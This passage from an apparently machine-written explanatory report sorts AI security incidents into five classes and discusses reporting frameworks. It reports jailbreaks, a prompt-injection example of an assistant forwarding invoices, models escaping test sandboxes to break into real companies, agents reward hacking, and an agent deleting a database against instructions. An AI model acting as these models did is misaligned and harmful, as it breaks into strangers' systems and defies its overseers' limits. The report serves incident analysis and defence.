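# Kinds of AI security incident: jailbreaks, platform misuse, product flaws, corporate breaches and model-initiated actions

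## What gets called an AI hack, and the parts of an AI product that can fail

An AI security incident is an event in which people attack an AI system or use one against someone else, or in which the system itself gets into computers that nobody meant it to enter. News reports tend to call any of these a hack. In the summer of 2026, they used the word and its synonyms for at least five kinds of event involving Claude alone, the family of AI models that the American company Anthropic develops.

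In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported a way around the restrictions on a new Claude model. Anthropic rejected that description, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. The same month, a public vulnerability notice, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), recorded a bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that an attacker could use to extract a user's data. At the end of July, Nolan's *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (2026) covered break-ins carried out by the models, to which Anthropic later added a fourth. In August, Zorz's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (2026) described thieves taking over customers' accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse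 of AI* (2026) described extortionists and suspected state spies who had used Claude against their targets.

A reader who knows only that "Claude was hacked" cannot tell who did what to whom, or who has to fix it. Sorting incidents into five classes makes them easier to handle: jailbreaks, platform misuse, product flaws, corporate breaches and model-initiated actions. This is one way to divide them, not a scheme issued by a standards body.

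- A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards are meant to block.
- Platform misuse is a person's use of an AI product, with or without a jailbreak, to harm third parties.
- A product flaw is a defect in shipped AI software that lets an attacker do what the design forbids.
- A corporate breach is unauthorised entry by people into the systems or data of an AI vendor or its suppliers.
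- A model-initiated action is entry into a system, or damage to it, that a model carried out and no person intended.

The August account thefts don't fit neatly into this scheme, because the thieves got in through customers' infected computers, not Anthropic's. Classifying such cases takes some knowledge of the parts of an AI product.

### The layers of an AI product

What a customer experiences as "the AI" is a stack of separate components, and different people control them.

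| Layer | What it consists of | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | The numerical weights that training produces, with whatever refusals training has built in | The vendor; for a model with downloadable weights, anyone with a copy |
| Safeguards around the model | Classifiers, monitoring, account checks | The vendor, or whoever hosts the model |
| Application | The chat window or coding tool that passes text to the model and runs its commands | The vendor, or another company building on the model |
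| Account and permissions | Passwords, login sessions, access keys, and the files and tools the model may use | Mostly the customer |
| Corporate and research systems | Servers holding weights and customer data, staff accounts | The vendor and its suppliers |
| Test sandboxes | Isolated machines for training and evaluating models | The vendor, or the outside firm running the test |

A model and its safeguards can be separated, which news reports often miss. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic built two releases on one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Some of the protection is in the weights, because models are trained to decline dangerous requests. The rest comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that run alongside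 the model, check requests and outputs during a conversation, and block what looks dangerous. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Vendors can also ban accounts. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy.

The application controls which text reaches the model and which of the model's commands take effect. Claude Code, for instance, normally asks the user's permission before it fetches a page from an unfamiliar site. In the bug that INCIBE catalogued, the software treated all of huggingface.co as pre-approved. Outsiders can publish models and data on that site, so Claude Code would fetch an attacker's files from it without asking. A software update fixed the bug. According to GitLab's advisory database, customers with automatic updates already had the fix, and the others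 had to install it themselves.

Accounts fail in more familiar ways. The malware in the August thefts copied login cookies, the small files that keep a browser signed in. As Zorz points out, two-factor authentication protects only the login itself, so a thief with the cookie is treated as a customer who has already logged in. Anthropic could sign the victims out, remove their saved payment methods and refund the unauthorised charges, but it could not remove the malware from their computers. Thieves also target API keys, secret strings that let a program use a model at the account holder's expense. Anthropic found that one criminal group had stolen a victim's API key and used it to run further attacks for about three weeks.

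The vendor's own systems, behind the product, hold the model's weights. Anyone who stole the weights would have the model without the classifiers and account checks. Suppliers give attackers more ways to get in. In April 2026, Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had accessed a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, through a supplier's environment. One member of the group worked for a contractor, according to Fortune (2026), which cited Bloomberg.

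A sandbox is an isolated computer environment from which a program or model should not be able to reach anything else. Software settings create this isolation. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) contrasts this with the "air gap" of a nuclear plant, where engineers physically cut a system off from the internet. Sandboxes also tend to have deliberate openings, because a model needs software to do realistic work. OpenAI's test machines could install software packages through an internal store, and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Booth that this connection alone meant the environment was not truly sealed. An OpenAI employee added that models under evaluation ran on a system that nobody monitored by default.

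### Basic security terms

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use against a system, such as a missing password on a customer database. Once a vulnerability is publicly known, it usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, such as a script that finds the unprotected database and copies it. Finding a vulnerability is often much easier than writing a reliable exploit for it, so it matters which of the two a model has done.

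*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to report security incidents involving AI agents, takes its definition of "attack" from the ISO/IEC 27000 standard: an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to gain unauthorised access to it or make unauthorised use of it. Someone who tries a thousand stolen passwords on a login page has carried out an attack even if none of them works. A breach occurs only when someone or something actually gets into a system or its data without permission, as when the suspected extortionists in Anthropic's September report took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider.

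Harm is the damage that results. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions much AI regulation borrows, lists injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and damage to property as harms. An unauthorised charge on a customer's card is a small example.

"Incident" is the hardest of these words to define. The OECD uses it for an event involving an AI system in which harm occurred, while other definitions, as Pustozerova and colleagues note, vary in how far they include events that only came close to harm. The Claude test break-ins meet the stricter definition. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) lists them on the grounds that a malfunction directly caused unauthorised access. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In August 2026 Anthropic reviewed its internal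 tests and found several misconfigured sandboxes whose gaps its models had used, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports no compromise of any outside system.

Most of this vocabulary developed to describe attacks in which a malicious outsider exploits a vulnerable system and its operator suffers the damage. Pustozerova and colleagues use that model to distinguish security, which protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. A model that breaks into a stranger's server during a test doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the stranger has suffered an ordinary breach but no malicious person carried it out. The paper therefore treats the 2026 cases at OpenAI and Anthropic separately from the attacks on agents that are its main subject.

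### Prompt injection and how it differs from a jailbreak

A language model receives its input as one run of text, which includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of any web page or email that the application has fetched. Nothing in the design of current models guarantees that the model will treat only the first two as commands. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in something the model will read, and the model follows them. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message might contain a line telling the assistant to forward the user's invoices to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the attacker has directed its actions without having access to it.

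In a jailbreak, the user deliberately writes text that gets the vendor's safeguards to treat a prohibited request as permissible. In a prompt injection, the text comes from an outsider, and the model treats it as a legitimate instruction. The user is deceived into believing that the assistant is still working on the task it was given.

Refusal training and classifiers are meant to catch dangerous content, but forwarding an invoice is an ordinary request that becomes an attack only when it comes from someone other than the user. Protection therefore has to come largely from the application and its permissions, for example from a rule that the assistant must get the user's agreement before sending anything to a new address. According to GitLab, reliably exploiting the Claude Code bug required a way to get untrusted content into the model's context, the text it is working from. The injection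 would supply the instruction, and the overly broad approval list would let it through. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* covers flaws that researchers demonstrated in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the problem is not confined to one vendor.

But attacks that depend on properties specific to AI models are still a small share of all attacks. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers, because these methods are cheaper and more reliable.

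### What an agent can do that a chatbot cannot

A chatbot returns text, which a person then has to act on. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The model writes a command, the application runs it and adds the result to the model's context, and the model uses that result to write the next command. This continues until the task is done or something stops it. According to OpenAI's technical report on its models' intrusion into Hugging Face, the tools on the test machines included a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and a package installer, which is roughly what a human programmer has.

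So an agent can directly delete files, open accounts, or log in to a server with a password it has found. Criminals use these abilities too. Anthropic found that in most of the cyber operations in its September report, AI carried out or coordinated the work, including reconnaissance, exploitation and the removal of data, while people chose the targets and reviewed the results.

Incidents involving agents are also harder to investigate. The evidence from a chatbot incident may be a single prompt and its answer, but an agent incident can stretch over hundreds of steps, each innocuous when read alone, and may involve stored memory or other agents. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore argue that a report has to record the whole trajectory, including the tools the agent called and what it read from and wrote to memory. Without those logs, it may be impossible to establish whether an outsider planted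 an instruction or the model acted unprompted.

### Why vendors test hacking ability with safeguards reduced

Before releasing a model, vendors measure how well it can hack. They often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such exercises as deliberately open-ended, with no prescribed method.

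With the normal safeguards on, the test would largely measure the safeguards. A model that refuses to attack the target scores zero, and so does a model that can't. The vendor needs to tell these apart because the first becomes dangerous as soon as someone finds a jailbreak, and because how strong the release safeguards need to be depends on what the model can do. To estimate maximal capability, OpenAI (2026) therefore ran its test without the classifiers it uses in its products and with "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes".

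"Safeguards off" can mean several things. In the Anthropic tests that went wrong, the models lacked the usual classifiers and misuse monitoring but kept their safety training. For some other tests, the company uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training too. Outside evaluators and some early-access partners who do defensive security work also get models with reduced safeguards.

The arrangement makes protection depend on the sandbox. Anthropic concedes that such testing "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. Hacking tests are also hard to contain, because they reward persistence and ingenuity in getting round obstacles, and vendors run them many thousands of times. Yet Anthropic acknowledged in its August review that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the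 configuration of the test environment.

Evaluators can monitor a model while measuring its full capability. Anthropic has since added a classifier that allows the hacking the exercise calls for but flags unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or leave the sandbox. When the classifier flags a command, it blocks the command from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

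## The questions that sort a report into a class

Reports of an AI "hack" rarely include the class of incident, but they usually contain enough facts to work it out. Readers can classify most reports by asking four questions in order.

1. Did anyone or anything reach a system or data without the owner's permission? If not, the report concerns a jailbreak or a product flaw that nobody has exploited.
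2. Did a person intend to get into that owner's system? If not, it is a model-initiated action.
3. If a person did, whose system was it, and was the AI the attacker's tool or the way in? Entry into the systems of an AI vendor or its supplier is a corporate breach. If the system belongs to someone else, the case is platform misuse when the AI was the tool, and an exploited product flaw when an AI product was the way in.
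4. Which layer failed, and what repair would have prevented the event? If nobody reached anything, the answer separates a jailbreak, where the safeguards failed, from a flaw in the application. Otherwise it tests the class already chosen and shows who has to act.

### Applying the questions

The question about permission concerns what happened to somebody, so a demonstration doesn't count. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public records about AI agents, codes harm as realised only when a real party suffered a consequence. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. A paper on the attack calls it a "real-world" exploit in its title, but Kumar and colleagues code it as demonstrated because they found no documented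 harm to a customer. In this report's terms, it was an unexploited product flaw.

Permission covers actions as well as access. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions to change nothing. The agent was allowed access but not allowed to delete anything, so the answer is still yes, even if the data is restored. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, which describes the networking company's 2026 revision of its AI risk framework, states that a verified rollback may clear a label based on the outcome, but the violation stays on the record.

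Some incidents cause harm without anyone breaking into a computer system. For example, a fraudster can have a chatbot write love letters that persuade a pensioner to send money. This is still platform misuse, because a person has used an AI product to harm a third party, so it helps to look for people who were harmed as well as systems that someone entered.

The question about intent specifies "that owner's system" because somebody always intends some kind of break-in during a hacking test. In one test that Anthropic reviewed in September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 was ordered to attack a fictional target but attacked a real company with the same name.

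Prompt injection gets the opposite answer, because the person who hid the instruction wanted the assistant to forward the invoices, even though the user and the vendor did not. Cisco makes the same distinction between "the agent drifted on its own" and "something pushed it", saying the two need different controls. Readers often can't tell from early news reports which happened. Pustozerova and colleagues list several possible origins for an agent's harmful action, including a malicious tool, bad input data and faulty communication between agents, and they want incident reports to record who or what first initiated it. Until someone has checked, "unknown" is an acceptable answer. Kumar and colleagues attach a warning flag to records in which the agent's causal role is debatable.

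Intent also comes in degrees. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that many incidents fall between the deliberate and the unforeseeable and result from negligence or recklessness. If a tester mistypes an address and the model attacks a stranger's machine, the procedure classifies this as a "model-initiated action" because no person intended to enter that machine. But the model did exactly what the tester typed, so the label is a poor guide to blame. Hoffmann treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

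Whether the AI was the attacker's tool or the way in depends on where the weakness was. If criminals use a model to write scripts that break into a hospital's network, the model is the tool and the weakness is in the hospital's defences. If they hide text in an email that makes the hospital's own AI assistant send them patient records, the assistant is the way in. The AI was neither in the account thefts of August 2026, because the malware would have worked much as it did against a shopping site.

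The question about layers is needed because two events with the same result can need different repairs. *Position*, a paper by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues on how to report attacks on AI systems, gives the example of model stealing. A thief can send a model many queries and train a copy on the answers, or can get into a server and copy the model file. Practitioners tend not to distinguish the two, because either way a model has leaked. But only copying the file is a corporate breach, and better server security would not stop a thief from training a copy on the model's answers.

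Sometimes no single layer has failed. Pustozerova and colleagues describe incidents in which every component works as expected and the weakness arises from how the components interact. In these cases, an accurate answer names several layers, and probably several parties who need to make repairs.

### Three invented reports

A newspaper could run any of these under the headline "AI hacked".

*A student posts screenshots of a chatbot writing a convincing fake email from a bank, after finding wording that got past its refusals.* The student did not access anyone's system or data. The safeguards failed, so this is a jailbreak, and the vendor has to retrain the model or adjust its classifiers. If somebody then sends the email to the bank's customers, that is a separate event of platform misuse with victims.

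*An accounting firm discovers that its AI assistant has emailed a client list to a stranger, after reading an invoice that contained hidden text.* The stranger obtained data without permission, and whoever hid the text intended that. The data belonged to the firm and was taken through the assistant, which points to a product flaw. But the class also depends on which layer failed, even if the attacker did exactly the same thing. If the vendor designed the assistant to ask before writing to a new address and a bug skipped that step, the product is flawed and the vendor has to fix it. If the firm had switched the confirmations off, the software worked as designed and the firm's own permissions failed, so strictly speaking there is no product flaw.

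*A hospital finds that an AI model has copied a table of appointments from its booking server. A vendor in another country had been testing the model against a practice machine, and the model had reached the internet through a connection that should have been closed.* The model took data without permission, and nobody meant it to enter any system except the practice machine, so this is a model-initiated action. The sandbox also failed, so the vendor has to close the connection, and the hospital has to change the default password that let the model in.

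The last report would be a case of platform misuse if an employee of the vendor had typed in the hospital's address out of spite. The model might have run the same commands, and the hospital's logs might look identical. The evidence that distinguishes the two versions is on the vendor's computers.

| Class | Who initiates it | Layer that fails | Who is injured | Who repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
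| Jailbreak | A user | Refusal training or classifiers | Nobody, until someone uses the output | The vendor, or whoever hosts the model |
| Platform misuse | A person with a target | Safeguards and account checks; often the target's own defences | A third party | The vendor blocks the account; the target closes its own hole |
| Product flaw | Nobody, until an attacker exploits it | The application | The customer | The vendor writes the fix; the customer may have to install it |
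| Corporate breach | An outside intruder or an insider | The systems of the vendor or a supplier | The vendor, and people whose data it holds | The vendor or the supplier |
| Model-initiated action | A model, during a task that a person set | The sandbox or the agent's permissions, together with the model's training | The system's owner, who may be a stranger, the user or the vendor itself | Whoever ran the model; the owner closes any hole the model used |

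### Five names for different kinds of thing

The classes in the table are different kinds of things, so a single incident could involve most of them. A jailbreak is a technique. A product flaw is a condition, which software can have for years without anything happening. Misuse is a way somebody uses a product. A breach is an event with a date, and a model-initiated action is an event distinguished by who acted.

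So the classes can occur together. A thief might jailbreak a model, use it to find a flaw in a coding tool, and exploit that flaw on the laptop of an engineer at an AI company to reach the company's customer records. That chain involves every class except model-initiated action. Even platform misuse and model-initiated action can occur in the same incident, though not for the same attacked system. A criminal could direct an agent to attack one company, and the agent could then break into another without being asked.

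Dividing such cases before classifying them can keep them manageable. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of malicious attacks on AI agents, assigns each single attack to exactly one of eight classes and lets a compound incident combine several. The reviewers first decide whether the evidence for a compound incident shows one causal process or several distinct attacks. The same method works for news reports. Each step in the thief's chain is easy to label, even though the chain as a whole is hard to label.

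### What published schemes separate and merge

Many published schemes start from the difference between deliberate and accidental harm. Hoffmann derived six "mechanisms of harm" from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit. Three are intentional:

- harm by design, where the developer builds a system to do harm
- AI misuse, where only the user means harm
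- attacks on AI systems

The other three are unintentional:

- AI failures, such as errors and malfunctions
- failures of human oversight
- integration harm, where a system works as intended in a setting that doesn't suit it

The division is meant to identify whose behaviour has to change. Developers cause harm by design and users cause misuse, so the two kinds of harm need different interventions even when they look alike from outside.

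Platform misuse closely matches Hoffmann's AI misuse. Jailbreaks and exploited product flaws both count as attacks on AI systems, although only flaws usually have a clean software fix. A model-initiated action would presumably count as an AI failure, which puts a model that breaks into a company in the same group as a sentencing tool that overstates the risk posed by black defendants. Many corporate breaches fit none of the categories, because Hoffmann requires a direct link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm, and a thief who copies customer records from an AI company's server may never touch a model.

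*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditors, has a still broader category called "Security and Misuse". It covers attacks on AI, ordinary cybersecurity weaknesses and harmful use, which together include nearly everything in the first four classes. Unintentional failures go under "Reliability". The stated reason for the split is that threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. The split makes sense for deciding which specialist to call, but it does little to help an auditor tell a jailbreak from a stolen database.

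The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which the AI Incident Database also uses, has three fields. Entity records whether the main cause was an AI, a human or something else. Intent records whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. Timing records whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Deployment here means use by end users, not just by developers. Each field has an "other" value for unclear cases.

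These fields work well for identifying a break-in during a pre-release test, because an AI caused it and it happened before deployment. They are much less useful for the other classes, since a jailbreak, a case of platform misuse and a theft from a vendor's servers would all normally count as human, intentional and post-deployment. The intent field is also hard to apply to agents. If an agent enters a server to look for a test answer, it gets the result it was pursuing but its developer didn't expect, and the definition doesn't specify whose goal counts. The sorting procedure avoids this difficulty because it uses only people's intentions.

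Bieringer and colleagues distinguish defects from events, which schemes based on harm do not. Using terms from cybersecurity, they separate weaknesses and vulnerabilities from attacks and incidents. They define an incident as any event that actually or potentially jeopardises a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Because of the word "potentially", the definition includes problems that researchers find in security tests before anyone is hurt.

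The paper argues that neither existing kind of reporting suits attacks on AI. General AI incident reporting concentrates on who was harmed and how. None of the 29 fields in the OECD's draft format covered the attacker or the weakness exploited. Cybersecurity reporting does cover weaknesses, but it developed around bugs that someone can find in code and fix. Many weaknesses of AI models are common to almost all models, can appear with one input but not another, and have no reliable fix. This is a good reason to keep jailbreaks apart from product flaws, because a vendor can close a flaw in Claude Code with an update, whereas blocking one jailbreak may leave hundreds of variants. However, the scheme is narrow. The paper treats the use of AI to attack other people as a separate subject, and it defines AI security incidents as ones caused by attacks, which leaves out models that act on their own.

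Cisco has merged one pair of categories and added a new one. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) set out the framework's first version, which had 19 top-level "objectives", defined as the goals of an attacker. Jailbreaks had one objective and prompt injection came under another, "goal hijacking". Cisco merged the two in 2026 because researchers disagreed about how to label the hardest cases, many techniques work for both, and the overlap made automatic detectors less reliable. Hoffmann also blurs the distinction by describing jailbreaks as relying on prompt injection.

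The merger makes sense for someone building a detector, which processes only the text meant to redirect a model. But it omits whether the user wrote that text or was its victim, which is the most useful fact for someone reading an incident report. Cisco's framework does distinguish inputs by source, but at a lower level.

The addition is "agentic autonomy failures", which covers agents that go off course without an identifiable outside instruction. It has three parts: excessive agency, where an agent exceeds its authority; goal drift, where it substitutes a different goal or adds work nobody authorised; and reward hacking, where it games the measure of success. Cisco files the Replit deletion under excessive agency and the OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face under both reward hacking and excessive agency. Neither case fitted naturally into a framework built from attackers' goals, because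 neither had an attacker.

### The missing attacker

Reporting in ordinary cybersecurity assumes what Pustozerova and colleagues call a "clear attacker-victim topology", in which a hostile outsider attacks a system and the victim is whoever runs it. Much of the field's practice depends on this. Because the victim runs the vulnerable system, they have the logs, can report what happened and can install a patch that makes the next attack less likely to succeed.

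OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that much of this sorting fails for a model-initiated action. The company says the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed", so on its account there is no malicious actor to name. Hugging Face ran the systems that were breached but not the models, and it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without the records that would have explained it. OpenAI had those records but did not connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July. OpenAI was also a victim, since the agents had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters.

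The repair is split in the same way. Hugging Face could protect itself by fixing the flaws that the agents had exploited, but it could not stop the agents from trying elsewhere. They had already broken into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform. Only OpenAI could isolate its sandboxes better or change how it trained the models.

A reporting form built on the usual assumption works badly in this case. If it asks for the attacker's identity and motive, the victim must either leave the space blank or name the vendor, which wrongly implies that the vendor acted intentionally. If the form goes only to the operator of the vulnerable system, it doesn't reach the company that can prevent a repeat.

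VERIS, a widely used vocabulary for recording incidents, covers accidents as well as attacks. According to the Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview*, an actor in VERIS can be malicious or not, and can act intentionally or unintentionally. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *VERIS Methodology* notes that ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour from the research organisation MITRE, does not cover unintentional errors.

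VERIS can also handle an incident with two victims. Verizon's *This Framework Ain't Big Enough for the Both of Us* explains that the company's researchers split such an incident into two linked entries, one from each victim's standpoint, so that each victim gets the preventive measure it needs. The Hugging Face case could be recorded this way, with one entry for Hugging Face and another for OpenAI. But the Queensland overview's examples of outside actors are criminal groups, lone hackers, former employees and governments, and someone would still have to decide whether the actor in the Hugging Face entry was OpenAI or its model.

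### Whether a scheme can be both exclusive and informative

An ideal classification would give every incident exactly one useful label. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether incident taxonomies can cover every case with categories that don't overlap, without becoming too coarse to be informative.

It is hard to make labels both exclusive and informative. The surest way to make them exclusive is to sort by one property at a time, but an incident has many properties that matter. Sorting incidents into intentional and unintentional, for example, leaves little overlap but gives little information about each one. Adding properties only partly helps. The MIT taxonomy has three fields with three values each, which allows 27 combinations, yet three of the five classes used here fall into the same one. Its "other" values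 give every case a place, but only by recording that the answer is unknown. Schemes with richer categories are less exclusive. Hoffmann notes that several mechanisms can be active in one incident, for example when someone attacks an AI system in order to misuse it. *Agents of Chaos* gets exclusive classes for single attacks partly by covering only malicious attacks on agents.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that a repository can use several taxonomies at once because they answer different questions, such as why an incident occurred or what harm it caused. The AI Incident Database deliberately uses several, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Kumar and colleagues apply the idea within a single record, with separate fields for who acted, how the event became public and whether anyone suffered harm. Sidhu and colleagues say that legal definitions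 do have to be reconciled, because they create obligations.

This reply seems right for the five classes too. They work better as tags than as mutually exclusive categories, and an incident with two tags usually has two repairs. The drawback is labour, since someone has to apply each additional scheme to every record. According to Sidhu and colleagues, none of the taxonomies that the AI Incident Database hosts has covered the whole database.

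## Jailbreaks: getting prohibited help from a model by prompting alone

In a jailbreak, the attacker sends and receives only text, through the same chat window or programming interface that every customer uses. On a well-defended model, the request must get past a classifier and the model's own training, and the answer must get past a classifier too. Other systems later search stored conversations for signs of misuse.

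Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article for security practitioners, describes jailbreak methods in general terms. People reword a dangerous request, lead up to it over a long conversation, or disguise it in a form that the model can read but the safeguards don't detect.

A jailbreak produces an answer in one user's conversation, and the answer may be wrong. The user does not gain access to the vendor's servers or other people's chats, or to the model's weights, since only the answer computed from them is sent back. Other customers still get the same model with the same safeguards. A jailbroken agent can do more than write, but only with the tools and files the user has given it. Some criminals jailbreak models to help them attack someone, and the attack is then platform misuse.

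### Bypassed refusals and bypassed classifiers

Classifiers run separately from the model, so the model's training may still lead it to refuse a disguised request that gets past them, and they may block a request that the model would have answered.

When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. A screenshot of an answer to an alarming question may therefore show the safeguards working as designed. To establish that a jailbreak took place, an investigator has to know which model replied and whether the vendor meant to block that answer.

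### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic distinguishes three levels of jailbreak by how much the technique unlocks. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers should have blocked but that was probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them with the same technique.

The breadth of a jailbreak matters because serious harm usually takes several steps. Someone who gets help with only one step still has to do the others unaided, whereas a universal jailbreak may help with all of them.

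Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak vary, even within one company. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a technique that reliably produces prohibited responses whatever the question. In an earlier account of its safeguards, from 2025, Anthropic required detailed and accurate answers to most questions within one domain. A technique that worked on 60% of questions about chemical weapons and on nothing else could meet the 2025 definition but not the other. Anyone who announces a universal jailbreak should therefore state the subject and the success rate.

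People also use "jailbreak" to mean getting a model to reveal its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's text. Anthropic does not consider this a security risk or try to prevent it, and it publishes Claude's system prompts. A system prompt shows how the developer told the model to behave, but it doesn't help anyone do something dangerous. If a developer put a password in the prompt, revealing the prompt would leak the password, but the developer's mistake would be storing it there.

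### Blocking more means more false alarms

A classifier can let a dangerous request through or block a harmless one. Vendors can reduce the first kind of mistake by making the classifier block requests more readily, but this increases the second. Harmless requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a low error rate affects many people. If a million requests include 100 dangerous ones, a classifier that catches 99 of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block about 10,000 harmless requests.

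Hacking is a hard subject for classifiers because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders, and the classifiers should block them all.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), are part of a security professional's job. The company blocks them too, until it has better ways to confirm who is asking.
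- Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. The company expects to allow many of these requests and still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign uses include debugging and fixing known flaws. The classifiers are not supposed to block these, but sometimes do.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless or nearly harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. This provides some protection against jailbreaks, because a request that only slightly deceives the classifier still falls within the margin and is blocked. The margin also affects legitimate users. While researching the article on jailbreak scoring, the writer at Resilient Cyber asked Fable 5 for recent literature on the subject, and the classifier handed the conversation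 to Opus 4.8.

Because of this trade-off, the share of harmful requests a vendor blocks means little without the share of harmless requests it also blocks. A model that refused every request would be secure but useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, including a test of whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques.

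### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, all users lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks because of a disagreement about one jailbreak. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June, together with Mythos 5. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times before the release and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

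The first public claim of a jailbreak came from Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker. Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents to get answers on sensitive cyber and chemistry topics, and also posted what he described as the model's system prompt. Anthropic denied that the posts demonstrated a real jailbreak. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the public evidence remained in dispute and the company had not confirmed that the system prompt was genuine. Anthropic does not treat a leaked system prompt as a failure of its safeguards, so even a genuine one would not have settled the dispute.

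A different finding led to the suspension. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon called administration officials about the report on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks.

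An official said that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. But an Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. to demand the removal of both models within 90 minutes, citing a national security threat without giving details. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

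#### The government's position

The administration considered the finding a threat to national security. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had set, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration before release. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness". The source said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access, but had dismissed the finding as isolated.

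This position does not depend on Amazon's results being dangerous. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so only safeguards keep the public from using what Anthropic itself describes as hacking ability beyond all but the most skilled human experts. If outsiders got past those safeguards within three days, an official could reasonably worry about what the next technique would unlock.

#### The company's position

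Anthropic told the administration that the technique was simple and revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, and that other models could produce the same results. It later tested this last claim and found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight comparison models it lists, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

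Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and says the company did not pay her. She told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked the kind of question defenders ask. Willison (2026) quotes her argument that removing a model's ability to answer such questions would make it worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) likewise presents the shutdown as a dilemma over tools that help both attackers and defenders.

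#### Weighing the two

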